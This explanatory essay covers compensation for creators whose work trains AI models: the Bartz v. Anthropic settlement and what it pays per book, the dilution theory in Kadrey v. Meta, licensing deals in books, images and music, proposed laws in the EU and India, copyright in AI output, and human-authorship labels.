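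The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a guide for claimants, explains that Alsup then let the three authors represent other owners of the pirated books, but only on the piracy claims. His ruling on training therefore applies only to those three.

Piracy alone was enough to threaten Anthropic. American law sets damages per work, usually at least $750 and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the 482,460 books in the settlement, that comes to between $362 million and $72 billion. A few months before the trial, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about four times the lower figure. Its deputy general counsel told Fortune that the deal would resolve "remaining legacy claims" and stressed that the court had found the training to be fair use (*Anthropic reaches $1.5 billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case*, 2025).

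Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, which it says it did not use to train any commercially released model. Authors give up only claims about how the company copied and used their books before 25 August 2025. They can still sue over anything its models produce or the company does later. Some objectors asked for a licensing scheme or for Claude to credit its sources, but the judge held that these requests went beyond the settlement.

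The settlement doesn't set a price for training. Under Alsup's ruling, a company needs only one lawful copy of a book to train on it. If the 482,460 books cost $30 each, Anthropic could have bought them all for about $14.5 million, or 1% of what it is paying in the settlement, and each author would have earned the royalty on one sale.

### The payment per book

Owners claimed 440,490 of the books, or 91.3%, a very high rate for a class action. The judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.5 million from the $300 million they first requested. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) calculates that this is still about $2,953 an hour. About $1.38 billion remains after fees and expenses. The author Courtney Milan, quoted in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), calculates that this comes to $3,127 per book.

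According to the Bartz v. Anthropic settlement site, the first payments were scheduled for the week of 23 November 2026. They are $2,203.56 per book, about 70% of the total. The rest should follow once Anthropic makes its final deposit, which the Authors Guild says is due within 30 days of the company's stock-market flotation in November.

What an author gets depends mostly on the contract with the publisher. The table uses Milan's estimate.

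| Author's position | Author's share | Payment per book |
|---|---|---|
| Self-published, or has regained the rights | 100% | $3,127 |
| Trade or university press, standard split | 50% | $1,564 |
| One of two co-authors, standard split | 25% | $782 |
| Textbook, if the publisher gets 85% | 15% | $469 |
| Textbook, if the publisher gets 95% | 5% | $156 |

The half share for trade publishers annoys many authors, who wrote the books and feel they suffered most of the harm. Writer Beware points out that Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles in the settlement, which would bring it about $21 million. In the publishers' favour, an exclusive licence makes them legal owners of the publishing rights, and the authors' half is a bigger cut than they usually get from sales.

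Textbook authors have no standard split with their publishers because their contracts vary. Albanese (2026), in *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process*, reports that many of their publishers are claiming 85% to 95%. An author who disagrees has to negotiate with the publisher and can then go to a court-appointed arbiter. Hiring a lawyer to win back $1,000 rarely makes sense for one author, but a publisher can spread its legal costs over thousands of titles. Kim Pawlak, who runs the Textbook and Academic Authors Association, told the court that educational authors make up roughly a quarter of the class.

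Many authors get nothing because nobody registered their book with the US Copyright Office in time, which was often the publisher's job. Macmillan has offered to compensate its authors for this failure. In September the Authors Guild (2026) asked other publishers to do the same and to give up their claims on books long out of print.

The Anthropic settlement gives authors little incentive to write new books, because it pays for files the company downloaded in 2021 and 2022, and an author gets the same payment whether or not they write again. The money may still help a novelist pay the rent while writing.

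The settlement gives authors a reason to register the copyright in their next book. If online registration costs $65 and an author sees a 5% chance of another settlement that would pay them $1,564, the expected return is about $78, which is more than the fee. The settlement also gives AI companies a strong reason to avoid pirate sites, but almost no reason to pay authors more than the price of a copy.

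Some authors are seeking more than the settlement offers. The owners of 1,802 books left the settlement by the deadline, and about 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed their own lawsuits. Lawyers who want a share of the fees and one dissatisfied class member filed appeals in August, but the appeals did not stop the administrator from scheduling the first payments.

### Whether dilution counts as harm

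Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court (the US District Court for the Northern District of California) decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a similar case that 13 authors had brought over Meta's Llama models. He also found the training to be fair use, but largely because the authors had argued their case badly.

One test of fair use is the effect on the market for the original work, which lawyers usually take to mean sales lost to copies. Chhabria thought a model could also harm that market by producing so many competing books that human authors sell fewer, even if none of those books copies a sentence. This is called the dilution theory. He expected the harm to vary by type of book. Readers would still buy a famous novelist's work, but a flood of machine-made mysteries might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed.

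The writers suing Meta offered almost no evidence of market dilution. Winters and Mechling (2025) quote Judge Chhabria's statement that "meaningful evidence on market dilution at all" would have kept the writers' case going. He had raised the issue himself, repeatedly asking at the hearing whether AI content could flood the market, according to Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025).

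Alsup had rejected the same argument. He compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also creates competitors, and said copyright law isn't meant to prevent that. Chhabria replied that a model lets one person produce countless competing books in almost no time, which a class of schoolchildren can't do.

Fundamentally, the judges disagreed about what the law protects authors from. Alsup's position fits the usual rule that copyright covers expression and leaves everyone free to compete using the same ideas. R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) defends that position under the heading "Competition Is Not Infringement". Chhabria's defenders can answer that the developer did copy expression when it trained the model, so the only question is whether to excuse that copying. The statute requires courts to consider the copying's effect on the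 market, they can add, and doesn't limit the kinds of effect that count. The US Copyright Office took the same view as Chhabria in a May 2025 report, while acknowledging that this was uncharted territory.

Alsup's analogy seems weaker the more scale matters. A law that allows a few thousand new novelists a year need not allow a million machine-made novels. But relying on scale also makes the theory hard to limit. Mass Law Blog objects that it could penalise a technology for "making art easier", which cheap cameras and word processors also do. The blog suggests that collective or compulsory licences might work better than case-by-case rulings.

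Proving dilution would also take several steps. Suppose a novelist who earns $5,000 a year has lost 10% of sales, or $500, to AI books. If the defendant's model wrote 30% of those books, its share of the loss is $150. Suppose also that the same model, trained only on licensed and public-domain text, would have written books that sold half as well. Copying then caused $75 of the loss, a tenth of the $750 minimum in statutory damages for one infringed work.

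The 30% step matters less for fair use than for damages, because courts also consider what would happen if many companies behaved like the defendant. The last step matters a lot and is the hardest to measure. The Kindle sales data described earlier, which show falling revenue for novels without AI text, are evidence about the 10%, not about what the model learned from copyrighted books.

No later ruling has settled the disagreement. In September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit issued the first federal appeals decision on AI training, in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence. ROSS had trained a legal search engine on material derived from the headnotes (short summaries of points of law) in Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database. R Street Institute reports that the judges called this use "minimally transformative, at best" and ruled that it was not fair use.

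The decision is a win for rights holders, but Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, explained before the hearing why it might not apply to the chatbot cases. ROSS's software didn't generate text, the headnotes aren't very creative, and the two companies sold rival products. A court can find ordinary market harm in that case without deciding whether a flood of new romance novels counts as market harm.

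Law360's *IP Notebook* calls the theory unsettled. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* advises lawyers that the next cases will depend on market impact and that plaintiffs will need economic evidence.

*Training on Trial (2026)* notes that the two judges also disagreed about piracy. Alsup found the pirated library infringing, but Chhabria did not treat the source of the books as decisive. If other judges follow Chhabria on both points, a company's risk will depend much more on how its model affects sales than on how it got the books.

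A win on dilution would also pay the wrong people in some cases. A novelist who first published after the developer collected its training data can lose as many readers as one who published earlier, but has no copied book to sue over.

### Licences for books and pictures

Companies that hold a lot of work can sell licences without waiting for the courts. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered some non-fiction authors $2,500 each to let an AI company train on a book for three years, with the same amount going to the publisher. Authors could refuse. The $2,500 is more than the $1,564 that most authors will get from Anthropic, and it is payment for the training itself. If publishers routinely offered it for new books, the novelist in the earlier example would need 3,500 buyers instead of 4,000 to cover the cost of writing. But the offer covered existing books, so it encourages new writing only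 if authors expect similar offers later.

The stock-image company Shutterstock was licensing pictures to OpenAI by 2021 and set up a contributor fund in 2022. The company pays photographers and illustrators according to how much of their work is in the datasets it sells, and they can opt out of future datasets. In January 2023 it said the fund had paid hundreds of thousands of artists.

Shutterstock reportedly earned $104 million from AI licences in 2023. If it passed on a fifth of that to contributors, spread evenly over 500 million pictures (both round numbers for illustration), each picture would earn about 4 cents a year, and a photographer with 1,000 pictures would earn about $42. The few cents from a new picture would be far too little to pay for a day of shooting. A busy contributor might still welcome the money, since the pictures already exist and the fund requires no further work.

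### Music companies, Suno and Udio

The big record companies sued the two best-known AI song generators, Suno and Udio, in June 2024. Suno has admitted in court that it trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, according to NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026). By February 2026, Suno had over two million paying subscribers.

Universal Music settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with both Udio and Suno in November. Udio agreed to become a closed service, where users can't take songs elsewhere, and promptly stopped downloads. Suno agreed to replace its models with licensed ones and to limit downloads. Artists can choose whether to let the services use their voices and names. Universal and Sony were still suing Suno when Warner settled.

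Download restrictions may help musicians more than the fees do, because a song that stays inside Udio can't compete for a share of a streaming service's royalty pool. The entertainment lawyer Krystle Delgado told NPR that without such restrictions, AI songs will drown out human ones "by simple math". AI songs still attract few genuine listeners on Deezer, so the loss to musicians is so far more a risk than a measured drop in income.

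The companies kept the financial terms private, so outsiders can't tell how much reaches musicians, but a rough calculation shows why it may be little. If Suno's two million subscribers each pay $10 a month, it takes in $240 million a year. If it split a quarter of that equally among the owners of 60 million recordings, each recording would earn $1. A singer's 100 recordings would bring in $100 a year, and a contract that gives the singer a quarter of licensing income would leave $25. A star whose voice users request by name could earn far more, because a service can't get that voice elsewhere.

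Musicians without a label get nothing from these deals, although a company that trained on nearly everything online probably used their songs too. Some have filed their own lawsuits. Ron Gubitz of the Music Artists Coalition, an advocacy group, told NPR that his members aren't against AI but want "clarity, consent, and compensation". Label deals provide some compensation, but the label decides how clearly to explain it.

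In September 2025 Stim, the Swedish society that collects royalties for more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, introduced a licence for AI companies. Licensed companies pay fees and a share of their revenue, and must use technology that traces which songs an output draws on. The first company to take the licence was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up.

Stim's licence comes closer than the label deals to rewarding new work, because a member's next song can earn royalties too. It avoids the label's cut, but it covers only compositions, so a developer that wants to train on recordings still needs permission from their owners. Like other methods for measuring contribution, the tracing is less reliable for one song than for a large archive. The income also depends on customers. If a start-up with $1 million in revenue paid 10% of it, Stim's members would get about a dollar each.

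### Proposed laws in Europe and India

Developers will buy licences of this kind only if they believe they need them. In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution to put more pressure on them. Its members want developers to list the copyrighted works they used, and said failing to do so could amount to infringement. They also want payment for past use and help for individual creators to license their work through groups. But they rejected a general licence that would let any developer train on everything for a flat fee. The resolution isn't law, since only the European Commission can propose EU legislation.

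The demand that AI companies list the works they train on could matter more than it seems, because creators can't ask for payment if they don't know their work was used. Most British authors in one survey didn't know whether anyone had trained AI on their work. But an illustrator who learns that a model was trained on 200 of her pictures still has to bargain with a company that could easily do without them.

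In December 2025 a committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a compulsory licence. Developers could train on any lawfully accessed work without permission, and creators could not opt out. Once developers sold products based on that training, they would pay a share of revenue at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. One national body would collect and distribute the money. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and preferred to let developers train for free unless owners opted out.

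The Indian plan would pay creators who are too small to negotiate, without anyone having to prove that a particular model copied a particular book. But creators could not refuse to have their work used for training. The Unsplash photographers who shared less after their pictures entered a training set might not share more in return for a small payment, especially if they objected to the training more than to the lack of pay. The European approach suits creators who want to refuse, or who own enough work to bargain with.

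Neither settles how to divide the money. If a national body paid per registered work, people would have an incentive to register machine-made works in bulk.

### Copyright in machine output

The American rule on AI output limits what people can earn from work they didn't create themselves. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture, listing his AI system as its only author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, holding that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

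Few people want to name a machine as the author, but it is harder to decide how much a person must contribute. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that writing prompts alone isn't enough to make someone the author of the output, because the user doesn't control how the software carries them out. People can still protect text they wrote, changes they made to AI output and the way they arranged it. The Office had applied this reasoning in 2023 to the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, protecting Kris Kashtanova's words and the arrangement of the pages but not the individual pictures, which Midjourney generated.

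The lack of copyright in AI-written text gives human novelists an advantage in principle, but it does little harm to authors who use AI as long as nobody knows they did. If AI wrote 80% of a thriller, a rival may legally copy those passages and sell them for less. But the rival doesn't know which passages they are, and would risk a lawsuit over the other 20%.

Copyright registration makes hiding AI use riskier. Applicants must declare AI content that is more than trivial, and a knowingly false declaration can invalidate the registration. An author who lies may discover that the registration is invalid only when they need it, for example to claim money from a settlement like Anthropic's. That is a serious threat to someone with a bestseller, but not to someone who publishes 200 novels and expects most of them to sell a few hundred copies.

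### Labels that readers can and cannot see

Since September 2023 Amazon has required people who publish through its Kindle service to declare AI-generated text, images and translations, but it does not pass this information on to shoppers. Work that AI created counts as "AI-generated" even if the author then edited it heavily. Authors need not declare "AI-assisted" work, which they wrote themselves and used AI to polish. Two novels could therefore mix human and AI writing equally, but Amazon would require a declaration only for the one that AI drafted.

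Keeping the declaration private gives authors less reason to lie, because readers who dislike AI never see the answer. But then the answer can't help those readers, or the human authors who would benefit if readers could tell their work from AI's. Amazon might use the answers to limit recommendations of AI books, as Deezer does for AI songs, though there is no public sign that it does.

Authors have started to label their books as human-written. In January 2025 the Authors Guild launched a "Human Authored" certification mark, at first for its members' books. An author who signs an agreement that a person wrote the text can print the mark on the cover. The agreement allows minor uses of AI, such as checking spelling. The public can look up certified books in a database.

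The Guild relies on authors' honesty and on its right to act against misuse of the mark. How useful the mark is to readers depends on who applies. Suppose that 60 of 100 novels are human-written. If all 60 authors apply and 10 of the 40 AI users cheat, 60 of the 70 marked books are human-written, or 86%. If only 15 of the 60 apply and the same 10 AI users cheat, the share is 60%, which is what a reader would have guessed without the mark.

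So the scheme needs many honest authors to join. They would be more willing if the mark increased sales, but the experiments on labels don't settle whether it does. A publisher could test this cheaply by putting the mark on only some copies or shop pages and comparing sales.

The mark is also the only measure here that doesn't involve an AI company. It can raise an author's income only by changing which books readers choose, so it can benefit future books as much as existing ones.

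### Small payments and large rights holders

AI developers object to most of these payments on principle. They argue that a model learns patterns from books to produce something new, which is what fair use is meant to allow, and that a duty to license everything would be impossible to meet. The R Street Institute, which supports their position, notes that the Supreme Court refused to ban the video recorder in 1984 and that a court approved Google's book scanning in 2015. It argues that flexible rules let useful products develop in both cases.

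History only partly supports the AI developers' case. Google's scans helped readers find books, and the video recorder played the film the studio had made, but neither could produce a competing book or film. However, a developer that had to negotiate with every author might simply train on less, which would give authors no money and users a worse product. Large AI companies could also afford licences whose price would shut out small ones.

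Others want creators to be paid but doubt that the money will amount to much. If a government took 5% of $20 billion in annual AI revenue, it would raise $1 billion, or $100 for each of 10 million creators. Better enforcement wouldn't change that amount, because so many people have a fair claim. Some of the authors interviewed in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) also consider Anthropic's payment of about $3,100 a title small compensation for a threat that will continue.

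The deals made so far also favour whoever owns many works. Bloomsbury gets $21 million from the settlement, while most authors get one or two payments of about $1,500. Shutterstock sold the pictures and decided how much of the money to pass on. Warner negotiated for its singers. This reflects the companies' stronger bargaining position. Creators would not necessarily do better without these companies, because few creators could have sued or negotiated alone.

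Creators object that they never agreed to the use, and that a small price doesn't excuse taking work without permission. The Authors Guild says the settlement "does not come close" to remedying the harm to publishing. Many of its members value the right to refuse more than the payment, and a levy can't give them that right.

The size of each payment for new work also depends on who receives it. The same $1 billion could fund 20,000 grants of $50,000, each enough to support a writer or illustrator for a year or more, but nearly all of the 10 million people whose work trained the models would then get nothing. The fund could instead pay all of them a small amount, but $1 billion is probably too little to do both.
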